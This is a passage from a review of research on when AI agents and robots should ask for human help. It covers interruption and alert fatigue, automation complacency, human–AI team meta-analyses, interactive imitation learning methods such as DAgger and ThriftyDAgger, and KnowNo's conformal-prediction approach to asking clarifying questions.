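Interrupted participants worked faster, but on a 20-point scale their average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. Each session was short, so the experiment can't show whether people get used to interruptions or wear out over a working day.

The supervisor's questions concerned the email work in one session and unrelated matters in another, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. People worked equally fast in both and reported similar stress. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a question is easy to deal with just because it concerns the user's own project. None of the interruptions in these experiments helped the person, whereas an agent's question can improve the person's plan. The experiments therefore measured only the burden of interruption,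 which has to be weighed against that benefit.

### Monitoring and rare errors

An agent can avoid asking questions by working alone while the user watches for mistakes, but people are not good at this kind of watching. Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they normally do when someone starts an agent and goes back to their own work. Removing the other tasks doesn't solve the problem, because people who monitor a system that rarely fails get worse at it the longer they watch, according to vigilance research cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

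Rare errors are the easiest to miss because checks so seldom find one. If one plan in five is bad, the user finds errors often enough to have a reason to keep checking, but if only one in 100 is bad, nearly every check finds nothing, and a user who stops checking may notice no ill effects for months. Suppose a user catches 90% of the errors of an agent that gets 20 plans in 100 wrong, but only 30% of the errors of an agent that gets five in 100 wrong. Per 100 plans, the user misses an average of two bad plans from the first agent and 3.5 from the second, even though the second agent makes a quarter as many errors.

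Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Bad advice may also lead people into errors they would have avoided on their own. Margondai and colleagues report an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice didn't significantly help. Both experiments deliberately gave people faulty advice, so they measure how readily people follow it,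 not how often they would encounter it at work.

### Overridden drug alerts

A warning could direct attention to the few cases that need it, but people who get many warnings may stop reading them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts in prescribing software about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 alerts. Those who received 20 or fewer overrode 70% on average, while the 40 people who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Reviewers examined the records behind 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate.

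But people can override many alerts and still be paying attention. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts about dangerous combinations of drugs, of which prescribers accepted 40%. The study's reviewers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Many of the overridden alerts gave no good reason to change the prescription, even though the clinics had already screened out warnings of little clinical importance.

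Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue, which need different remedies. People may have too much work to separate the useful alerts from the rest, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. A penalty for repeated questions, like the one in SAGE-Agent, addresses only desensitisation.

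Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Users can easily fall into the same habit with approval prompts from coding agents, which they can clear with a single keystroke.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

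Even a distracted person may correct enough errors to be worth consulting. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of how well people and AI perform together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

In the analysis, "augmentation" means that people and AI together do better than people alone, and "synergy" means that they do better than either people or AI alone. The differences are measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone.

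Individual experiments varied widely around these averages. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports that in spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, it reports 81% for people alone, 73% for AI alone and 90% for the combination. Both results fit the average synergy given by Margondai and colleagues, which was +0.46 where people alone outperformed AI alone and −0.54 where AI alone did better. Malone's explanation is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

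Simple arithmetic provides another reason. Suppose the AI is right with probability A, and a person reviewing its answers corrects a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones. Their combined accuracy is A + (1 − A)f − Ab, which is higher than A only if

f/b > A/(1 − A).

If the AI is right 60% of the time, a person has to correct its wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil its right ones to improve on its accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time, the ratio has to exceed nine, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found synergy in only three of seven medical studies. In the other four, the AI outperformed unaided doctors, and the doctors working with it did not correct enough of its errors.

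Combinations tended to lose on decisions, such as diagnosing a patient or forecasting demand, and to gain on creating content, such as text or images. MIT Sloan reports that the average synergy for creation tasks was positive and significantly higher than for decisions, but only about 10% of the papers looked at creation. Planning with an agent includes both kinds of task, since drafting an itinerary together is closer to creation, while approving or rejecting a finished one is a decision.

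### Replies and newer analyses

The experiments in the 2024 analysis may have given people little chance to do well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies in that analysis. Participants typically made about 30 judgments in one session without practice. Only ten of the studies included conditions with feedback on whether answers were right, which people need in order to learn when the AI is reliable.

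Average synergy was −0.17 without such feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. But the +0.30 average is based on only 24 results, and none of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Users of planning agents get some feedback, such as a missed connection, but it may arrive weeks after they approved the plan. They may never learn about a better hotel that the agent failed to find.

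Newer AI doesn't appear to have eliminated the losses, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 results from 420 papers, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains significant. People checked only a little of the agents' work, although a second AI model found no incorrect numbers in a sample of 30 papers.

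A person working with a model can do much worse than the model alone. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Single judgments and multi-step plans

Most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, such as judging whether a hotel review was fake, had a correct answer that didn't depend on the person. Plans also depend on preferences, which the user knows better than the agent, and human-AI combinations did well where the person was better than the AI. The agent may know more about questions of fact, and the losses in these experiments are a further reason not to let the user overrule it on them.

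This suggests dividing the work so that the user sets the preferences and the agent does the search. Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task than where they didn't, though they caution that the comparison was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. How people review the AI's work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This gives some support to co-planning over approval at the end, though the studies concerned medical judgments.

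Plans also have many steps, so small effects on single judgments can add up. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the plan. Working alone, the agent succeeds 60% of the time. A person who raises the accuracy of each step to 97.5% lifts the success rate to 78%, while one who lowers the accuracy to 93% reduces the success rate to 48%. Either way, the person has to review ten steps, whereas correcting the specification takes one intervention and affects every step that follows.

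## Robot learning experiments with demonstrations and advice

Unlike in the ten-step plan above, one robot error often makes the next more likely, because a bad movement can leave the robot in a position where the next movement is harder. Robotics researchers have therefore looked closely at when people should correct a robot. Their experiments also include a benefit that the decision formulas left out: a robot can learn from a correction, so one takeover may prevent many later failures.

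### Drift away from the demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a robot from human demonstrations. A person performs the task while a computer records each situation and the action the person chose, and a neural network learns to choose the same actions. The trained network is the robot's policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into its next action.

The recordings contain only the situations that a competent person gets into. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so they include few examples of steering back from the edge. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves towards the edge, where the policy has few examples to imitate and is more likely to steer wrong again.

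Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed how bad this can get in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps and the policy errs with probability ε in the situations from the recordings. If the robot always returned to a familiar situation after an error, it would make Tε errors on average. But if one error can spoil all the remaining steps, the average can reach T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the robot would average 0.1 errors in the first case and up to 10 in the second.

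Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects human input in the situations the robot itself reaches. It works in rounds:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy from the recordings.
2. The robot runs its policy, and the person gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reached.
3. The robot adds these answers to all the earlier data, learns a new policy and runs again.

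Over the rounds, the data gradually include situations caused by the robot's own mistakes. In the driving case, the person now supplies the missing examples of steering back from the edge. The person can also control the robot part of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy leads the robot into many situations that would never arise under a better one.

Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, DAgger can find a policy whose extra errors grow roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the robot reaches by itself and u is the most that one error can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the errors no longer compound. If the error is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing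 game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that the proof assumes the policy can reach a low error rate in the situations it visits, and that adding corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

### Watching the robot or waiting for a request

DAgger is a lot of work for the person, who has to supply an action for every situation the robot visits. The person also does this without controlling the robot, so they can't see what their answers would lead to. Later methods let the person take over for several steps in a row, but these methods differ in who decides when that happens.

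HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, is a human-gated method, meaning that a person decides when to take control. The person watches the robot, takes over when it seems to be going wrong and returns control when that seems safe. The robot then learns from the person's actions. The person can catch mistakes that the robot doesn't detect, but has to watch all the time, and people monitor machines poorly when little goes wrong.

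In a robot-gated method, the robot asks a person to take over when it needs help, so the person can do something else between requests. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced one such method, SafeDAgger, for self-driving cars. It trains a second network to predict whether the robot's next action is close enough to the expert's, and the expert takes control if it isn't. Robot-gated methods share a weakness with overconfident language-model agents, because a robot that fails to recognise a problem won't ask for help with it.

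Researchers still use constant watching alongside robot-gated methods, in which the robot decides when to ask for help. In the experiments on a real robot arm in *Q-OIL* (2026), a person watches the arm throughout training, which lasts up to 10,000 steps, and intervenes with a hand controller. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) combines the two approaches. The person watches only the first one or two runs, and the robot uses the takeovers from those runs to set its threshold for asking for help, which it adjusts after each later demonstration.

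### The burden of switching

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues give a formula for the burden of takeovers in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021):

B = C × (L + I).

C is the expected number of context switches from robot to person (takeovers) during a task. L is the delay from switching to the person and back, and I is the average number of actions the person performs per takeover. The unit of time is one action, so if walking to the robot and back to one's desk takes as long as ten actions, L is 10.

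The table applies the formula to three hypothetical ways of helping a robot.

| Takeovers | Burden if L = 0 | Burden if L = 2.5 | Burden if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 takeovers of 2 actions | 20 | 45 | 120 |
| 2 takeovers of 10 actions | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 2 takeovers of 20 actions | 40 | 45 | 60 |

With a delay of 10, two long takeovers impose half the burden of ten short ones, even if the person performs twice as many actions in total. The short takeovers are better only if the delay is under 2.5.

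*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning slightly earlier. SafeDAgger returns control as soon as its second network predicts that the robot can match the expert. This prediction is often premature, so control can switch back and forth several times over one difficulty. While the person is in control, LazyDAgger compares their actual actions with what the robot would have done, instead of relying on a prediction, and returns control only if the gap is well below the level that triggers a request. During training it adds small random errors to the person's actions, so that the robot gets examples of recovering from a wider range of positions.

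LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger on three simulated walking robots, and its policies performed at least as well. But the supervisors in these simulations were trained programs, which have no other work to interrupt. LazyDAgger also required longer takeovers in some tasks, so on two of the robots its total burden was lower only if each switch took more time than 7.6 actions on one and 4.3 on the other.

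The result was clearer in a test where a real robot, helped by a human supervisor, had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. The robot could hand control to the supervisor but no longer learned from the help. Over ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions and succeeded eight times. SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions and succeeded twice, because it often took control back before the supervisor had finished the difficult part. If each switch takes as long as five actions, the total burden is equivalent to 148 actions for LazyDAgger and 299 for SafeDAgger. Ten trials of one task can't show exactly how large the advantage is, but a gap between two and eight successes is unlikely to be all luck.

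### How ThriftyDAgger chooses its moments

A robot can need help because its situation is unfamiliar or because a familiar situation demands more precision than it has, and ThriftyDAgger tests for both. For example, threading a ring over a peg is familiar after 30 demonstrations, but the robot can still wedge the ring against the side.

It measures the novelty of a situation by training five policies on different random samples of the demonstrations and calculating the variance among the movements they output. The five policies output nearly the same movement where there are many demonstrations, but their outputs differ where there are few, because each policy has too little data to predict the movement reliably.

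To estimate risk, another network learns from past attempts how likely the robot is to complete the task from a given situation, and the risk is 1 minus that probability. The estimate is reliable only in situations like those the network was trained on, but the robot already asks for help in unfamiliar ones because of their novelty.

The person states a budget, which is the share of steps at which they are willing to receive a request, and ThriftyDAgger uses it to set the thresholds for novelty and risk. With a budget of 1%, it sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of the situations visited so far exceeded, and recalculates it after every attempt. Exceeding either threshold triggers a request, so the total can be nearly twice the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

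The conditions for handing control back are stricter. The robot's proposed action must be close to what the person is doing, and the risk must be below its median, not just below the level that only 1% of situations exceed. This prevents a robot that has just escaped from a difficult position from getting control back while it is still likely to fail.

After training in simulation with ThriftyDAgger, the robot threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. But the person performed about 4,150 of the 10,000 training steps under ThriftyDAgger and 1,700 under HG-DAgger, so some of the improvement may come from more data rather than better timing. The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person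 must help each time. In a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions than HG-DAgger but succeeded 52 times against 56.

### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues then tested how these methods affect people who have something else to do. Ten participants aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, each supervised three simulated robots threading rings. Under the robot-gated methods, they played a game of matching pairs of cards until a chime signalled that a robot needed help. Under HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. Everyone tried all four methods in random order, for about ten minutes each. The table gives the averages.

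| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | not played |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs. On two scales from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They had trouble tracking three robots at once with HG-DAgger, while SafeDAgger kept interrupting the game, often with requests about very similar situations. ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger got similar ratings, so ThriftyDAgger's large performance gains over LazyDAgger didn't come with a clear reduction in workload.

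The burden formula counts switching and acting but not watching, so it can compare one robot-gated method with another but understates the burden of a human-gated one. If L is 10, the formula gives the human-gated HG-DAgger a burden of 304 and the robot-gated LazyDAgger 320. But in the study, HG-DAgger took up the participants' whole attention, and they found it more demanding.

Because each person tried every method, ten people are enough to show a difference this large, but too few to show how much people vary. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether supervisors get tired or start ignoring the chime. The results also depend on the settings. SafeDAgger used a fixed threshold that marked about a fifth of all situations as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger aimed for 1%, so SafeDAgger might have interrupted less if its threshold had marked fewer situations as unsafe. The simulator waited for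 each keypress while a person was in control, which a real robot holding a slipping object can't do.

### Late takeovers and imperfect teachers

These early methods mostly assumed that the person responds immediately and acts correctly. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) pointed out that classical theory treats the source of answers as unbiased and consistent, and that people are neither. Recent work addresses particular kinds of human error.

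A person supervising a robot may take over too late. If the robot veers off a path and the person takes control just before it hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that late takeovers generally taught simulated robots less than prompt ones. The researchers had planned to delay some takeovers deliberately, but their human experts were often late anyway. Sometimes the experts didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the robot would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as the robot improves and people come to trust it, much like the complacency other studies found in people monitoring automation.

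With their method, LfDI, the person reports afterwards roughly how much error they tolerated before stepping in. The method then compares stretches of behaviour. A stretch that made a tolerant supervisor take over must be worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let pass. The robot learns from many such comparisons which actions led to the takeover, including actions well before it. Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes than with methods that ignore the delay, and no loss of performance. The person has to answer an extra question about each takeover, but can do so at the end of the session.

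People also cause errors when they take control, because they hesitate or move abruptly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, handles this by discarding data, so that the robots learn only from stretches, typically a second long, in which a person supplied every action. *AutoIntervene* (2026) makes the switch easier. The operator holds a pair of control arms that copy the robot's movements while it works alone, so the arms are already in the right position when the operator takes over. This lowers L in the burden formula, although the operator still needs time to understand what has gone wrong.

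People can also confuse a robot without making a mistake. When two ways to push a block are equally good, a person may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that measures its uncertainty by disagreement then asks for help with a choice that doesn't matter. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Fleet-DAgger* that this is one reason requests based on uncertainty worked less well with human supervisors than with programs. The problem may get worse with several supervisors who have different habits. *IIFL* (2023) extends the approach to such groups.

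### One person and many robots

Companies already run far more robots than anyone could watch one by one. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Amazon reports operating more than a million, and its tactile picking robot signals workers to take over items it can't handle. When several robots need help at once, a person or a system has to decide which one to help first.

Hoque and colleagues proposed judging such decisions by the return on human effort. For N robots and M people, it is

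return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

where the reward is usually the number of tasks completed. As a hypothetical example, suppose one person supervises ten robots. With one method, the robots complete 60 tasks and the person helps for 29 minutes, so the return is 0.1 × 60/30 = 0.2. With another, they complete 50 tasks with nine minutes of help, and the return is 0.5. The measure strongly favours the second method, but a warehouse that loses more from ten missing deliveries than from 20 minutes of wages would choose the first.

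In the Fleet-DAgger method that did best, supervisors first help robots that are stuck, then those that are most uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, stuck robots wait, because the whole fleet learns more when a supervisor demonstrates the task to a working robot than when they pick up a fallen one. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It gained less in a task where a robotic hand turns a cube, because the robots were still so poor at the task that the stuck ones usually dropped the cube again after being helped.

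The supervisors in those simulations were programs that moved between robots instantly. With two people and four real robot arms pushing blocks, the method still did best, but only narrowly. The return on human effort also does not account for switching, so ten takeovers of two actions each count the same as two takeovers of ten actions each. A fleet could therefore achieve a high return by constantly interrupting its supervisors. *I3L* (2026) separately reports the number of takeovers, their duration and their share of the robot's working time. These are all the inputs the burden formula needs except the delay.

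The number of robots one person can supervise is still largely a matter of estimates. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person had to help one robot in four tasks and multiplied by ten to estimate that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time. These are averages, so they don't show how often several robots would need help at once. At the highest figure, if each robot needed help independently of the others, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time. The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots, and an operator supervising ten would switch often.

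The burden on people should fall as the robots learn. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures and lets people share control of several robots. After two rounds of further training, the system's human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system, Sirius. But ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, so it had more room to improve.

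### Whether more advice is better

Advice takes less effort than a takeover because the person doesn't have to perform the task. In 2022, researchers disagreed about how often a robot should get advice. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero tested this in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. The robots used reinforcement learning, which means they tried actions and repeated those that earned a reward. After some moves, a simulated teacher checked whether the hand had moved away from the target. If it had, the robot undid the move and tried another. This is a very limited kind of advice, because the teacher could only reject a move and never suggested a better one.

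The teacher gave feedback on between 0% and 99% of moves, with 20 robots at each frequency, and the robots then took a test without the teacher. More feedback didn't always help. For an industrial arm with seven joints, the lowest failure rate reached during training was about seven percentage points lower with feedback on half the moves than with none, but only two points lower with feedback on 99%. Earlier in training, when the fastest learners were failing 10% of the time, the failure rate was 81 points higher with 99% feedback than with none.

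A smaller arm with four joints showed almost the reverse pattern. Feedback on 99% of moves lowered the failure rate by 50 points early on, but these robots ended up three points worse than those that never had a teacher. No feedback frequency was best for every arm or at every stage.

Harnack and colleagues suggest that constant correction can make the task too easy. A robot that has to undo every bad move rarely finds itself in a bad position, so it doesn't learn to get out of one. Recorded demonstrations have much the same problem. The theorem that a free answer can't make an agent worse off on average doesn't apply here, because it covers a single choice, while feedback during training also changes what the robot gets to practise. The simulated teacher never tired and its time wasn't counted against the results, so the harm came from the frequency of the feedback alone.

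They propose changing the feedback frequency during training. An arm that started with no feedback, moved to 50% and finished at 99% learned quickly at first and kept improving later. They chose this schedule after seeing how the fixed frequencies had performed, so the experiment shows that a good schedule exists but not that anyone could have picked it beforehand. They suggest starting at a frequency at which an untrained robot fails 78–95% as often as it would without help.

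People can give only limited advice, and researchers study this by capping the number of times the teacher can advise. Suppose a robot faces 100 decisions, gets 20 of them wrong at random, and a person can advise on ten. Under early advising, the person advises on the first ten decisions, and under alternating advising, on every tenth. Either way, the advice prevents two errors on average, because the robot would have got the other eight decisions right. Importance advising also prevents about two errors, but they are more harmful ones, because the person advises on the decisions where a wrong choice would do the most damage. Under mistake correction, the person advises only when the robot is about to go wrong, so all ten pieces of advice prevent an error.

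In earlier comparisons that Harnack and colleagues review, mistake correction consistently did best. But it is the hardest advice to provide, because the person has to notice the mistake, reverse it and think of something better. In the example, the person would have to check about 50 decisions to find ten mistakes. A budget that counts only the pieces of advice leaves out this work, just as the burden formula leaves out the time spent watching.

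### Whether a robot's requests improve the teacher

People may get better at teaching a robot as they do it, and the robot's requests could help by showing them what it needs. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 people, who used a joystick to make a simulated arm push a cube past an obstacle. Each person first gave ten successful demonstrations from starting positions they chose. The robot then chose the positions for ten more. After that, people chose again, first for the same task and then for a new one with an extra obstacle.

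Half the participants got requests from the robot that went from easy to hard, starting with the cube close to the target. The other half got requests for the positions where the robot was most uncertain. The first group needed about 60% less time and had a median of five failed attempts, compared with 11 in the second. Some of the time saved comes from shorter demonstrations, because a cube that starts near the target has less far to go. Reported workload didn't differ significantly, possibly because people in both groups struggled with the joystick.

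When people chose the positions again, the median success rate of the robots they taught was 90% in the easy-to-hard group and 0% in the other group. On the new task, the medians were 45% and 0%. Eight of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group described the robot as learning step by step or working outwards from the target, and seven said they had changed their teaching to match. Only one person in the other group worked out that the robot was asking about positions where its confidence was low.

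This suggests that people can learn from requests they understand, but the success rates are weak evidence for it because each group's demonstrations trained a different learning algorithm. In a separate test, where both algorithms learned from the same expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard algorithm reached 100% on the first task and the other about 40%. The robots' results therefore reflect the algorithm as well as the teacher. A fairer measure is how much each group improved over its own first attempt. The median gain was 15 percentage points with easy-to-hard requests and zero with the others. Even this gain may come from practice, because no group gave the same number of demonstrations without requests from the robot.

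## Robot experiments in which the machine asks questions

Many robot failures begin with an ambiguous instruction that a person could clarify in a few words, with much less effort than giving a demonstration. If a person says "Place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, a robot that guesses may start a fire. The robot could ask which bowl the person means, but it first has to detect the ambiguity, and language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

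### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
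3. KnowNo discards every option that scores below a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

The format is multiple-choice because a model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, while the letters labeling the options are all equally short.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of options with a chosen probability of including the correct one. It requires held-out tasks for which people have already marked the correct option. Suppose there are 19 such tasks and the user wants the set to include the correct option 80% of the time. KnowNo ranks the scores the model gave the correct option in each task and uses the fourth-lowest as the cut-off. If a new task comes from the same source, the score of its correct option is equally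 likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19. The probability that it lands in the bottom four, and so falls below the cut-off, is 4/20, or 20%.

Suppose the fourth-lowest score is 0.25 and the second-lowest, which corresponds to a 90% target, is 0.10. The table shows what the robot does when it must choose among three bowls and the plastic one is correct.

| Scores for plastic, metal and glass | Cut-off 0.25 (80% target) | Cut-off 0.10 (90% target) |
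|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.37, 0.15 | Asks: plastic or metal? | Asks about all three |
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | Uses the plastic bowl | Asks: plastic or metal? |
| 0.06, 0.90, 0.04 | Uses the metal bowl | Uses the metal bowl |

With a higher target, the robot asks more questions, including some when the model's choice was already right. In the last row, the model has high confidence in a wrong choice, so the robot doesn't ask at either cut-off. The guarantee allows such mistakes in up to 20% or 10% of tasks, depending on the target.

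Errors add up over a longer task, so an 85% guarantee for each step wouldn't hold for the whole plan. KnowNo therefore sets its cut-off using the lowest score given to a correct step in each held-out task, which makes the guarantee cover the whole plan.

### How much help KnowNo needed

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 held-out tasks and tested it on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, but its instructions included only some of these preferences. In an office kitchen, a wheeled robot followed requests such as the one about the bowl. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their scores reach a chosen total, without using held-out tasks. The researchers set that total so that both methods planned equally well in simulation.

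| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (75% target) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen (85% target) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set for the same quality of plan, but it still asked often. In the sorting test, the person had to help at least once in 92% of the trials. In the kitchen, about 67 questions per 100 tasks raised the number of correct plans from 62 to 87. That is about 37 more correct plans per 100 questions, so most questions didn't correct anything. Asking this often is well worth it when a mistake could start a fire, but perhaps not when it would only put a block on the less preferred side of a bowl.

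KnowNo limits the amount of help the robot requests but doesn't weigh the burden on the person. The user chooses a success rate, and the robot asks as often as it must to reach it. If the model's scores are accurate, the method minimizes the average number of options, which isn't the same as minimizing the number of questions. It also doesn't account for how tired the person is or how much a mistake would matter.

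The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the held-out ones, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen may miss its target in another. Marking 400 tasks took about 1.5 hours when each involved a single step and four hours when they involved several, and the help rates don't include this time. The guarantee also covers only the plan, not the robot's movements, which is why the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks with an 85% target. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If one answer in ten were wrong, the share of correct plans in the kitchen could fall from 87% to about 80%.

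The guarantee doesn't require a good language model, because the robot compensates for a worse one by asking for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two multiple-choice options regardless of their content, KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### Successors to KnowNo

One way to reduce the number of questions is to train the model with the cut-off in mind. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalised a small model during training whenever a wrong option scored above the cut-off alongside the right one. They tested it on simulated grid-world missions, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key, with a target of 95% correct plans. Before training, the model needed help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps and the new method to 9.7%, so most of the improvement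 came from making the model better at the task. The model completed 49.8% of missions without help under the new method, compared with 41.2% under ordinary training. Both trained models produced correct plans 98.7% of the time, well above the target, which suggests that they still asked for more help than they needed.

Asking a question doesn't help if the robot understands the request but can't carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, therefore let the robot choose between acting, asking a question and asking a person to take over. The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements, and a learned simulator predicts where each would lead. A model that handles both images and text describes the outcomes and scores them, along with the option "none of the above". As in KnowNo, the robot asks a question if several options pass the cut-off. If only "none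 of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over and learns from their corrections.

One instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten sequences lead to the right-hand hole, a model asked directly tends to choose it and ignore that the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues had the model list the possible meanings, with a probability for each, then score the outcomes under each one. This worked better than telling the model to reason step by step, which made it ask about almost everything.

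In a cup task with a real robot, the person had to provide input at 6% of steps when the robot asked questions, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to intervene. The gap was much smaller in the block task (5% against 6%). But Yuan and colleagues count each question as a single step of input because they consider talking easier than steering a robot. This count doesn't include the effort of switching attention to answer a question, or, for HG-DAgger, the effort of watching the robot.

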